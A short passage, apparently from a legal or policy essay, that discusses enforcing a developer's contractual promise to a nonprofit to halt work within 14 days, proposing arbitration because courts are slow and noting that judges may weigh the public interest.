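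The main obstacle is that courts are slow. The wife in *Esther L.* waited more than three years for her judgment, and a 14-day promise could expire before the first hearing. The contract should let a single arbitrator order a halt within a day or two, and restart the 14 days when the developer actually stops. A developer that ignored the arbitrator would then still be in breach when the case reached a judge. Even so, the judge might hesitate to halt a large company's work at a nonprofit's request, and would probably consider the public interest. The developer would argue that the delay would harm the country, and government lawyers might support that argument in court.
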